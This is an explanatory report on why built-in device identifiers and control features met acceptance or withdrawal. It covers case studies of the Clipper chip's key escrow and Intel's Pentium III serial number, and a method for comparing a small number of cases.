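# Why some built-in device identifiers and control features were accepted and others were withdrawn

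## What is being compared, and how acceptance is judged

Many electronic devices are built with a number or mark that identifies the individual device, or with a function that lets someone restrict what it does. Phones, printers, tractors and computer processors all have such features, and since 2025 politicians and chip makers have argued over adding more of them to AI processors. Makers and governments give various reasons for these features, including deterring theft, protecting sales and helping the police, and the results have also varied.

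Mobile phones and Intel's Pentium III processor were both given a number that identified a single machine to people other than its owner, but only the one in phones became routine. Every device that joins a mobile network must have a unique number, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. ITU's *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020) describes how the network can check that number each time the phone switches on and refuse to connect the phone. Few owners object. Intel put a number that software could read into the Pentium III in 1999. Privacy groups protested, and a year later the company said that its next chip would have no such number, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000).

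About ten cases help explain why some of these features were accepted and others were withdrawn. They include the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the American authorities a way to decrypt communications; the nearly invisible dots that colour laser printers add to a page; the commands that make a stolen smartphone useless; and the software that stops a printer from accepting another firm's ink.

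### Terms

An identifier is a number or mark, unique to one device, that lets someone recognise that device again. A model number is not an identifier, because thousands of devices share it. A control feature is a built-in function that lets someone permit, limit or stop what a device does. An identifier does not control a device by itself, but it becomes a means of control once the owner depends on a service that someone else runs. For example, a network operator that can recognise a phone can also bar it.

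Firmware is software stored in a device to run its hardware, and usually only the maker changes it. A maker can use a firmware update to add or tighten a control feature after the buyer has paid for the device.

Owner control means that the person or firm that owns the device decides whether the feature acts. Third-party control means that the maker, a network or a government decides. A feature that benefits the owner still counts as third-party control if someone else decides whether it acts, as when a network blocks a phone that its owner has reported stolen. The owner and user can also be different people, as with a company laptop, so owner control may give the employee no say.

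An opt-in feature is off until the owner turns it on, and an opt-out feature is on until the owner turns it off. Some features are neither, because the owner cannot turn them on or off.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is secrecy, because people do not oppose features they have never heard of. If that is right, hidden features should last until someone exposes them and then meet opposition, while openly announced ones should meet it at launch. Testing this requires the dates when each feature was launched, became public and met opposition. It also requires a careful definition of "public", since a maker can publish a feature in a technical standard that hardly any buyer will read.

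Another possibility is that owners tolerate features they control themselves but resist those that others can control. Here the ability to read an identifier and the ability to trigger a control feature need separate entries, because a website that can read a serial number has a different kind of power from a maker that can shut a machine down. The entries are based on what each party is able to do, so a maker with a remote lock is counted as having that power even if it promises never to use it.

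A feature may also draw less anger if owners can decline it. The default setting matters because many people never change it. Owners have no real choice, however, if declining the feature stops the device from doing its basic job, such as when a printer will no longer print.

Owners may also judge a feature by its stated purpose, accepting features that protect them and rejecting those that protect the maker's sales or help the state watch them. This explanation risks circular reasoning, because the purpose of any feature that survived tends to look harmless in hindsight. Taking the purpose from what the maker or government announced at the time, and noting any later use separately, guards against this.

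The last explanation concerns the market rather than attitudes. A maker that keeps an unpopular feature risks losing sales if buyers can get a comparable product without it at acceptable cost. If every product has the feature, complaints have little effect on sales. The alternatives have to be available when the buyer is choosing. Someone who discovers a lock in a printer they have owned for a year has no alternative until the next purchase.

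| Explanation | What to establish for each case | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | What the maker told buyers, and when | Told before purchase; published where few buyers look; unknown until outsiders found it |
| Who holds control | Who could read the identifier or trigger the control | Owner alone; owner and a third party; third party alone |
| Choice | The default setting, and whether the owner could refuse | Opt-in; opt-out; no refusal |
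| Stated purpose | The purpose announced at launch, and any later use | Mainly the owner's benefit; mixed; mainly the maker's or the state's |
| Buyer alternatives | What else a buyer could get when choosing | Readily available; available at a real cost; none |

These entries are rough, and some placements will be arguable. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, faced the same difficulty in political science when she had to rate how severely developing countries repressed organised labour without a standard measure. She wrote criteria for scores from 1 to 4, including whether unions could choose their own leaders and whether strikes were legal, and applied them to every country. She accepted that experts might disagree about adjacent scores, but argued that her scale was at least as precise as the verbal descriptions in the literature. Written criteria also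 let anyone who disputes a placement point to the criterion they think is wrong.

### Outcomes, and why backlash is not one of them

Each case has had one of four outcomes so far. A feature is "kept and used" if it stays in the product, does its job and faces no lasting organised opposition. It is "kept but altered" if it stays after the maker or a legislature has changed something that matters to owners, such as the default or who may use it. It is "kept though contested" if it stays while campaigns, lawsuits or bills against it continue, even if the maker has made some changes. It is "withdrawn" if the maker removes it, switches it off for all users or leaves it out of the next product generation.

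The scale measures what happened to a feature, not how owners felt about it. A feature may have been "kept and used" because owners approved of it, but also because they were indifferent, didn't know about it or had no alternative. The entries for secrecy and buyer alternatives are therefore important for interpreting the scale. Silence is decent evidence of acceptance if people knew about the feature and could have avoided it, but weak evidence otherwise.

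Backlash means public, organised opposition: boycotts, complaints, hostile bills, lawsuits or refusals to buy. It needs its own entry, separate from withdrawal, because research on boycotts gives little support for the idea that enough backlash naturally leads to withdrawal. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites past estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. King's earlier work covered boycotts prominent enough to be reported in national newspapers in the United States between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 target firms, or about 37 per cent, gave way.

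Those figures apply only loosely to device features. In King's 2011 data, religious grievances were the most common, at 23 per cent, and only 9 per cent of grievances concerned consumer product problems. A concession can also be much smaller than a withdrawal. King's explanation of how boycotts succeed is still relevant. He says in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, that the typical boycott has little effect on sales and that the best predictor of success is the amount of media attention, ahead of the number of consumers who join. He adds that, with so many boycotts under way, firms might do better to wait until the news moves on. A maker can therefore face loud opposition, lose few customers and keep the feature.

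A feature can also be withdrawn without backlash, because it costs too much or because nobody uses it. Even when there was a backlash, it need not have caused the withdrawal. According to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), Intel denied that pressure from privacy groups had ended its serial number, and a spokesman said that security firms had not taken it up. A company has obvious reasons to prefer that account, but the order of events cannot settle the question. Each case needs evidence of what the decision-makers were responding to.

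### Comparing pairs

Statistics are of little help with so few cases. The usual substitute goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who described two ways to reason from a few cases. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) illustrate the first, the method of agreement, with four students who go to the school nurse. Their lunches differed in almost everything, but all four had eaten coleslaw, so the coleslaw is suspected of making them ill.

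The method of difference instead compares cases that are nearly alike but have different outcomes. Suppose a fifth student ate everything the first one ate except the coleslaw, and stayed well. That pair is stronger evidence than the four sick students together, because the two students' meals differed only in the coleslaw. For devices, this means looking for two features that are alike in most of the five respects and differ in one or two, where one was accepted and the other withdrawn. The best pairs often come from a single maker that changed one thing, such as a default setting, and kept the rest.

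*The Comparative Method* (Collier, 1993), a review of political science research on small numbers of cases, explains the reasoning through the work of Arend Lijphart, who recommended studying "comparable cases". The researcher chooses cases that match on the factors not in question, which holds those factors roughly constant and partly replaces the control an experimenter would have. Lijphart ranked this method below experiments and statistics for deciding between rival explanations, but above the study of a single case.

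By this standard, the phone number and Intel's number are a poor comparison. Anyone who wanted a phone had to take one with a number, while someone buying a computer in 1999 could choose another maker's processor. The two numbers also served different purposes. Comparing them raises the question of why only one was accepted, but can't show which difference mattered.

### What about ten cases cannot settle

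Collier describes the basic problem, in Lijphart's phrase, as "many variables, small N", meaning that there are more possible explanations than cases to test them on. If each of the five factors were a plain yes or no, there would be 32 combinations, and *Paired comparisons* (2008) points out that working out which factors are necessary or sufficient could take as many as 32 cases. With three possible entries for each factor, as in the table above, there are 243 combinations, and ten cases cover at most ten of them. The essay argues that paired comparison makes sense as part of a research strategy but not as a formal proof, which seems right.

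Three of the five factors also tend to occur together. When a government requires a feature, it usually requires it of every maker, gives the owner no way to refuse and leaves control with a third party. Adding more such cases would not separate the effects of these three factors.

A more serious problem is that cases come to attention mainly through fights, which produce newspaper stories, court files and hearings. Few people study the serial number in a hard disk, because hardly anyone has complained about it and so there is almost no record to study. Geddes showed how badly this kind of selection can mislead, writing that studying only the successes yields "only half the information needed". Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied five successful countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all of them repressed labour, and concluded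 that repression helped growth. When she added slow-growing countries, the pattern disappeared. Differences in repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative.

Her other example is closer to the problem here. Growth in East Asia was unusually high, so choosing countries by region had much the same effect as choosing them by growth, even for researchers who simply wanted to study East Asia. Within the region, repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation. Similarly, choosing well-known device features means choosing features that people fought over, even if nobody intends it.

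Geddes's remedy is to define the whole population of cases and, if it is too large, sample it at random. That is not possible here, because nobody has a list of every identifier and control feature ever built into a product. The remaining option is to include features that survived quietly and check every supposed cause of failure against them. For example, finding that every withdrawn feature was under third-party control would mean little without counting the surviving features that were too, such as the identifying number in every mobile phone.

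Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four assumptions behind causal claims drawn from a few cases: that causes always produce their effects rather than just making them more likely, that there is no measurement error, that the outcome has a single cause, and that causes do not interact. None of these is safe here. A campaign may take off because a reporter happened to have time to cover it. The date when buyers learned of a feature is often a guess. The factors also very likely interact, since secrecy matters much more when a third party holds the control than when only the owner can use it.

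The comparison is therefore better at refuting claims than at proving them. One well-documented survivor is enough to refute the claim that a feature under third-party control never lasts. If the claim is only that such control makes withdrawal more likely, ten cases can make it more or less believable but can't settle it. Even a refutation depends on agreed terms. The article *Insights and Pitfalls* observes that disputes over biased case selection can stall over what the outcome is and which cases should be compared, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "accepted".

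A feature's outcome can also change. The feature may be routine for a decade and then become the subject of a lawsuit, or be withdrawn and return under another name. Geddes faced a similar problem with countries whose governments had changed, and scored each by its more recent regime unless that regime had held power for less than five years. This report similarly uses each case's latest settled outcome, gives its date, and notes very recent changes separately. The argument over AI chips has no settled outcome yet, so it cannot count as evidence for any of the five explanations.

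## The Clipper chip and government key escrow, 1993 to 1996

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The government would hold a spare key to every Clipper chip so that police with legal authority could still listen to a suspect's calls. Keeping a copy of a decryption key that can be released to the authorities is called key escrow. The Clinton administration announced the plan in April 1993 and had abandoned it by the end of the decade. Nvidia has since cited it as a warning against building kill switches into AI chips.

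The key escrow plan began with the TSD-3600, a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992. It sat between a phone's handset and base and encrypted calls to anyone with the same device, using the government's published cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a system with access built in. Officials persuaded AT&T to use the new Clipper chip instead of DES, and AT&T recalled the original models. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, gives an insider's account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011).

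### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher that used 80-bit keys, compared with 56-bit keys for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every Skipjack key would take an eavesdropper about 16.8 million times as much work as trying every DES key.

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid (September 1994), is the fullest public description of the escrow system. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the secret design for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme. They explain that each chip received three numbers before it went into a product: a 32-bit unit number, which was an identifier in the sense used in this report; an 80-bit unit key, also different in every chip; and a family key, which all the chips shared.

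The government used a computer to split the unit key into two components and gave one to each of two escrow agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, and a computing division of the Treasury. The split used an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, the components 0110 and 1101 combine to give the key 1011. Each component was as long as the key itself, and one component alone revealed nothing about the key. If each agent had instead held half of the 80-bit key, a dishonest agent would have had to guess only the other 40 bits.

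At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which encrypted that call only. Each chip then built what the designers called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It encrypted the session key with its own unit key, added its unit number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the whole 128 bits with the family key:

access field = E_family( E_unit(session key), unit number, checksum )

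Here E_unit and E_family mean encryption with the unit key and the family key. The phone sent this field along with the call. The other phone already had the session key and did not need the field for decryption, but its chip would not work until it received a field with a valid checksum.

A wiretap would have used the field as follows:

1. Police with a court order intercept the call and its access field. A special decryption machine removes the outer layer with the family key and reads the unit number.
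2. The police send the unit number to both escrow agents with proof of their legal authority, and a government attorney confirms that the wiretap is authorised.
3. Each agent takes its component to the police on a disk, and the machine combines the two into the unit key.
4. The machine uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.
5. The police erase the unit key by the end of the authorised period and send both agents confirmation.

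The designers hoped eventually to be able to decrypt a call within two hours of step 2. When Denning and Smid wrote, the escrow agents had not yet released a key component for a real case.

The design depended heavily on step 5 because a chip's unit key never changed. Anyone who kept the key could decrypt any call from that phone, past or future, that they had recorded. One industry organisation pointed this out during the public consultation and said a technical fix was possible. NIST replied that procedures for controlling the key were outside the scope of the standard, and that future chips could include technical controls.

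### What the government disclosed

The government told the public that the chip existed, what it was for and who could decrypt the calls. It kept secret how the Skipjack cipher worked, how the access field was built, and the family key. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that made the design a federal standard, explains that if the cipher were public, anyone could build a device that used it without escrow. Users would then have the government's strong encryption, but the police could not decrypt their calls.

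This reasoning makes sense, but it meant that buyers had to trust a cipher they could not inspect. To partly address this, the government invited five outside experts, including Denning, to examine Skipjack, and they reported no significant risk of a hidden weakness. The NSA also briefed Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin and let them post a summary on the internet. The agency published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

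Unlike a hidden serial number, Clipper's key escrow feature was public from the first day. Its opponents organised against it at once, as the secrecy explanation predicts for a feature announced openly. When they complained about secrecy, they meant the undisclosed details they needed to judge whether the feature was safe.

### Voluntary use, and pressure to adopt

NIST described use of the standard as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies, and the administration said it would not propose a law to limit other encryption. However, someone who bought a Clipper phone could not turn escrow off and still make encrypted calls.

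The government also had two ways to influence what firms offered, the first of which was its own purchasing. In *Clipper Encryption*, a secret briefing sent to the White House two months before the announcement, FBI director William Sessions (1993) set out a plan to buy 9,000 of the first 10,000 AT&T devices. They would cost about $1,000 each, or $9 million in total, and the leading candidate for funding was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Sessions argued that the phones would help police forces speak to each other securely, especially in drug investigations, and that they cost half as much as the secure phones the FBI was using. The order would also give AT&T a reason to cooperate.

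The other was export control. American law treated encryption products as munitions, and firms needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. According to Blaze, this discouraged firms from building strong encryption into their products at all. But firms could export escrowed products to most users after an initial review, Denning and Smid wrote.

In the Time article *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, Elmer-DeWitt (1994) explained that government orders would make Clipper cheaper while export controls would hold back its competitors. An encrypting phone is only useful if other people have a compatible one. If Clipper became the norm, someone who bought a different system might have a phone that nobody could tap but also "no one to call". Buyers could therefore have lost the alternatives to Clipper even if no law banned them.

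### The government's case and the opposition

Besides giving the government access to calls, Clipper offered the public a much stronger cipher than DES at a time when most people's calls were not encrypted. Denning and Smid argued that wiretaps had been essential in cases of organised crime, drugs, corruption and terrorism, and that encryption without escrow would end this source of evidence. NIST denied that escrow widened the government's powers, because police would still need the same legal authority. It also defended the cost, which it estimated at $14 million to set up the escrow system and $16 million a year to run it.

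Few of those who replied to the public consultation agreed. NIST received comments from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all those from industry and individuals opposed the standard. It counted their objections:

| Objection | Government organisations | Industry organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system were missing | 7 | 19 | 213 |
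| The cipher was secret | – | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 1 | 10 | 199 |
| The public needed guarantees against a later ban on other encryption | – | 5 | 200 |
| A standard was premature before encryption policy was settled | – | 8 | 181 |
| American firms would lose sales abroad | – | 8 | 28 |
| Criminals would be unlikely to use it | – | 1 | 20 |

These numbers are better evidence of an organised campaign than of general opinion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, and over 80 per cent of the 298 repeated points the group had made. The responses from the 22 government organisations are harder to attribute to a campaign, and seven of those organisations shared the concern about missing details.

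The consultation changed parts of the design but not its purpose. One comment led NIST to write the two separate key components into the standard. Another led it to make wiretapping easier by requiring the same session key for both directions of a call, so that police would not need court orders against both parties to hear the whole conversation. The Commerce Department approved the standard in February 1994.

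Opposition then grew. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of technologists concerned with public policy, ran an online petition against the chip. People could sign by e-mailing the words "I oppose Clipper", which one organiser demonstrated on the television news programme MacNeil/Lehrer. By March the petition had 45,000 signatures, according to Elmer-DeWitt, and some two dozen companies and trade groups opposed the chip. Some activists planned to boycott firms that used it.

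Time and CNN also commissioned a poll of 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to wiretap, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper after the pollsters told them about it. Unlike the other measures, the poll reached people who had not volunteered an opinion. But many of them were probably hearing of the chip for the first time, so their answers may have depended on how the pollsters described it.

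Sales, a better test of what buyers would accept, were poor. AT&T was the only company to release a full product based on the escrow system. According to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, the US government was the only major customer for the Clipper version of the TSD-3600, and many of the boxes sat unopened for more than ten years. The 9,000 units in the FBI's briefing were a planned purchase rather than recorded sales.

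### The flaw in the checksum

The access field was useful to the police only if users could not fake it. Blaze's 1994 paper "Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard" showed that they could. The NSA had lent him an early version of a plug-in computer card with a related chip that used the same kind of access field. Unlike the AT&T phone, the card let him send data straight to the chip and see how it responded.

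He began by testing which fields the chip would reject. It rejected a field from an earlier session and a valid field with any one of its 128 bits changed. The checksum had to be responsible, because a receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key and so could not verify the encrypted session key inside the field.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of decrypting to something with the right checksum. A user could therefore feed random strings to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string with the message, and the receiving chip would accept it too. Police who intercepted the message would find meaningless bits in place of the session key and unit number, while the user would still have the full protection of Skipjack.

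Denning and Smid estimated that the search would take 42 minutes on average, which works out at about 26 attempts a second. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled that time, so searching against a 32-bit checksum at the same speed would have taken about five years. The designers had left no room for a longer checksum, because the encrypted session key and the unit number already filled 112 of the field's 128 bits.

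The attack was impractical for phone calls because it took 42 minutes, and the AT&T phone timed out if it did not receive a valid field quickly. E-mail was a more realistic use, since the sender could prepare the false field in advance. Denning and Smid replied that the finished cards would count invalid fields and could pause or lock after too many.

The political effect was greater than the practical one. Someone passed a draft to the New York Times, which ran the story at the top of its front page. The government had asked the public to accept a secret cipher and a government store of keys in return for reliable police access, and an employee of the only firm selling the product had shown how to avoid that access using the chip itself. The reason for keeping Skipjack secret also looked weaker, because secrecy was supposed to stop people from using the cipher without escrow, and Blaze had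 done so without learning how it worked.

NIST replied officially on 2 June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. The statement correctly pointed out that the flaw did not expose users' calls to anyone. It added that the designers had known a determined user could defeat the access feature, and that such a person would more likely choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This was a sensible answer to Blaze, but it was awkward for the programme because critics had said from the start that criminals would avoid Clipper, and NIST had now described easy ways to do so.

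Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that the chip would have failed without it. A growing store of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Clipper also required a special chip when ordinary software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no cost. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released PGP, a free encryption program without escrow, in 1991. The cost argument fits the poor sales, but Blaze was one of the chip's critics, and the sales could equally reflect distrust. Clipper involved third-party control, mainly served the state and had easily available alternatives, so we can't tell from its failure alone which of these factors mattered most.

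### From key escrow to key recovery

The government next tried to promote key escrow without the chip. In 1995 officials proposed to relax export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved private agents held the spare keys. In October 1996 they offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if the firms committed to developing "key recovery", the officials' new name for key escrow. These plans dropped the secret cipher and the special hardware, and firms could choose their own designs. The police would still have had a way to obtain the keys, and export permission still depended on cooperation.

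Expert opinion was moving against the export controls. Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the subject. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported at the time that the council's panel of 20 academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs had called for looser export controls. The council's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), treated escrow as a broad idea that firms could apply in many ways, of which Clipper was one.

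By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules, letting firms sell mass-market products with strong encryption abroad without a special licence. This removed its main means of promoting key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) concluded that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, though privacy groups were still worried about surveillance. NIST did not withdraw the Clipper standard as obsolete until October 2015, according to the archived copy of its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

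The harm police had predicted was slow to appear. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, which covered 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He suggests that they had learned to get the unencrypted data, or the keys, from the computers at either end. The figures may understate the problem, because police are unlikely to seek a wiretap they expect to be useless. The figures also predate the encrypted messaging apps that hundreds of millions of people now use.

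### Recovery keys that companies hold

Spare keys became common for stored data because a firm that loses the only key to its encrypted files can no longer read them. Callers, by contrast, have no need to decrypt a phone call after it ends. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) includes a spare-key system from AT&T, Crypto Backup, for commercial or private use. An employer with such a system can still read its documents after an employee forgets a password or leaves.

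BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft's Windows, brought the same idea to home computers. It creates a recovery key for owners who are locked out. Many new computers save a copy to the owner's Microsoft account by default, though the owner can store the key elsewhere instead. Microsoft can read the saved copies, and a court can order it to hand them over. Forbes reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI the keys to three laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam. Microsoft told Forbes that it received about 20 requests for keys a year and often could not help because the user had not stored the key with it.

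Police can therefore use a stored BitLocker key to get much of the access that Clipper was meant to give them. Unlike with Clipper, a company holds the key, mainly for the owner's benefit, and the owner can opt out. Many owners have probably never thought about where their key is stored, so the lack of protest over the years is only weak evidence that they approve.

Apple normally holds keys to the backups that iPhone owners store on its servers. If owners turn on a setting called Advanced Data Protection, only they hold the keys, and Apple can no longer read the backups. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by this setting. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, saying that it had never built a back door and never would. Apple therefore kept the keys to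 those users' backups. The US director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

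## Intel's Pentium III serial number, 1999 to 2000

Intel's Pentium III serial number is a better guide than Clipper, which was a government project, to what happens when a company puts an identifier in its own product for commercial reasons. The serial number lasted for only one generation of home and office processors, whereas a different identifier that Intel later put in its server processors is still in use.

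### How the number worked

Intel set the 96-bit serial number during manufacture. Thirty-two bits gave the type of processor, which earlier Intel chips could also report, and the other 64 were different in every chip. Software read the number with the CPUID instruction, which any program could run without special privileges.

Another instruction switched off access to the number until the processor was reset, usually by restarting the computer, as Gladman (1999) explains in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written for the British civil liberties group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties. The reset requirement was meant to stop a program from quietly switching the number back on while the owner was working. But an owner who had switched it off also had to restart the computer before using the number for a purchase.

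In its launch announcement, Intel (1999) said the serial number would make internet transactions more secure and help companies keep track of their computers. For example, a bank's website could accept a customer's password only from a computer whose number the customer had registered, so a thief who had the password could not log in from a different computer. Software firms could also have tied a program to one machine to prevent copying.

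To get the serial number, a website had to send a program to the visitor's computer, and that program had to read the number and send it back, according to an Intel briefing for computer makers reproduced in The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs*. Most browsers warned users before they downloaded such a program. Many people wrongly believed that the chip broadcast its number. ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), relaying a Washington Post report, said that a computer with the chip would "automatically pump out" the number whenever it was online.

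The correction weakens the privacy objection but does not remove it. Any program the owner had accepted or installed could read the number and pass it on. Websites already recognised returning visitors with cookies, small files stored on the visitor's computer, but one company could not read another's cookies, and users could delete them. The serial number was permanent and the same for every program that read it, so two companies that collected it could match their records on the same person.

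### The boycott and the change of default

Intel announced the serial number on 20 January 1999. It originally planned to have the number on by default and to turn it back on at every restart if the owner had switched it off. On 25 January the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Privacy International and Junkbusters, a company that lobbied against intrusive marketing, announced a boycott. They altered the "Intel Inside" logo to read "Big Brother Inside".

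A few hours later, Intel said its control software would keep the number off unless the owner turned it on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) quoted an Intel spokesman as saying the company was responding to "a fairly consistent concern". This change was clearly a concession to critics, whatever Intel's reasons for later dropping the number altogether.

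The opt-in setting did not end the boycott. EPIC's David Banisar pointed out that websites could refuse entry to anyone who did not disclose a number, so the setting might give users little real choice. The organisers met Intel for two hours on 28 January and then said they would continue the boycott until Intel disabled the feature in the chips themselves, Tech Monitor reported. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology and two consumer groups wrote to Intel the same day. Their letter was more conciliatory, but they too thought that the number threatened anonymity on the web "whether the default is on or off".

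Politicians also objected to the serial number. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, had urged Intel to reconsider before the boycott began. In Arizona, where Intel had a large factory, the Republican state representative Steve May announced on 27 January that he was preparing a bill to ban the manufacture and sale of processors with serial numbers. Intel then asked to meet him, according to GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona*. The bill would also have stopped state agencies from buying computers with such processors, according to Brand's newspaper column *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* (1999).

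The new default was less simple than it sounded, because there were two ways to switch the number off. One was Intel's control utility, a Windows program. The other was a setting in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Intel recommended opposite defaults for them:

| | Control utility | BIOS setting |
|---|---|---|
| Default recommended by Intel | Number off | Number on |
| When it acted | While Windows was starting | Before Windows started |
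| Availability | Some computers came with it; other owners could download it or get it on a CD | Only on computers whose makers included it |
| Whom it would deter, in Gladman's view | Ethical software suppliers | All software suppliers, but not hackers or intelligence agencies |

Gladman noticed that, with the recommended settings, the number was readable from the moment the computer was switched on until the utility ran. Any installed program could have Windows start part of it during that time and read the number, whatever the owner had chosen. Intel preferred the BIOS setting to be on because few people knew how to change it, so those who wanted to use the number would otherwise have had trouble. But people who wanted to turn it off had the same difficulty.

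Intel also did not control what computer makers shipped. In February, Junkbusters accused Intel of misleading the public on this point, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). Intel replied that every maker would have the utility, even if some had to supply it on a CD. In its notes for the utility, Intel (1999) told users that the number was on until they installed it, and that the "vast majority" of Pentium III computers shipped that way.

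The largest computer makers, IBM, Dell, Gateway and Compaq, went further than Intel and said they would switch the number off in the BIOS, according to *COMPUTER MAKERS JOIN FORCES ON PRIVACY PROBLEM* (1999), a summary of a Los Angeles Times report from the day of the launch. Intel told computer makers that the machines with the BIOS setting off were mainly consumer models, and that corporate buyers could often choose the setting. The notes for the utility are dated January, so Intel may have written them before these decisions.

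The change of default is the closest this case comes to a controlled comparison. The maker, the chip and the number stayed the same, and the organised opposition continued. However, owners could not be sure that the "off" setting really disabled the number, so the comparison tests only an imperfect opt-in setting.

### Doubts about the off switch

On 22 February, days before the launch, the German computer magazine c't reported that software could make the number readable again. Its processor expert, Andreas Stiller, used a power-saving mode called deep sleep. On some computers, waking from this mode reset the processor, which made the number readable. Computerworld New Zealand reported that a small program sent over the internet could therefore read the number without the owner pressing a button.

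Intel said that c't had described a possibility rather than demonstrated an attack. It added that the control utility checked the setting every 15 seconds and would switch the number off again. This gave little protection, because a program can read the number in a fraction of a second.

On 10 March, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Canadian firm that sold privacy software, announced a program that bypassed the utility and copied the serial number into a cookie, even while the utility showed the number as off. The firm stood to profit from the publicity, but it put the demonstration on its website for Pentium III owners to try.

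On 26 February, the day the Pentium III went on sale, four groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. They asked it to stop shipments, make computer makers disable the number securely and open an investigation. They argued that Intel had deceived buyers by promoting a security feature without mentioning its privacy risks. Intel replied that it had been open about the feature.

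The groups added material to their FTC complaint in April. The Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation joined them because it feared that hate groups could use the number to find its members. An FTC spokeswoman said the agency did not disclose its response to a complaint unless it took action, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains*.

Gladman's group objected to Intel deciding for owners that the benefits were worth the risks, but not to the number in principle. It asked for the number to be off initially and controlled through the BIOS. This is the clearest support in the case for the explanation that acceptance depends on who holds control, though it comes from a civil liberties group rather than ordinary buyers.

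### Serial numbers in earlier chips

In March 1999, Intel admitted that a customer had found a working serial number in mobile versions of the earlier Pentium II (Oldfield, 1999, in *Network*). The company said it had included the circuit to test manufacturing and had meant to disable it before the chips left the factory, but some had "slipped through".

Magee (1999) reports in *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips* that an anonymous Intel chip designer claimed almost every Intel chip made with the same manufacturing process had the circuit, including all Celerons, the company's cheaper processors. Intel said only some did. Magee also found an identifier described in a published manual for the Pentium II Xeon, a server chip. According to Brand, Sun Microsystems, another chip maker, already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors.

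These chips fit the secrecy explanation fairly well. People did not protest against the earlier numbers, which they had never heard of, but they opposed the Pentium III number within days of Intel announcing it. However, the earlier numbers were mostly disabled and Intel was not asking websites to use them, so buyers might have cared little even if they had known. The campaign against the Pentium III was already under way when the reports appeared, so it is hard to say whether the discovery alone would have caused an outcry.

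### How much pressure was Intel under?

Intel's own count suggests that the campaign involved fewer people than its press coverage implied. In its March briefing, Intel said it was receiving a hundred or more queries a day about privacy. In 1994, when a flaw made the original Pentium get some divisions wrong, it had received thousands a day, although only about a tenth as many people were online. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, a hundred queries a day was at most a twentieth of the 1994 rate, or about a two-hundredth of the rate per internet user.

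The comparison makes the serial number look less troublesome than it was. Owners of a faulty Pentium had a reason to contact Intel, because they wanted a replacement. People who disliked the serial number could sign a petition, buy another computer or leave the number turned off. Intel also had an interest in reassuring computer makers, for whom it wrote the briefing.

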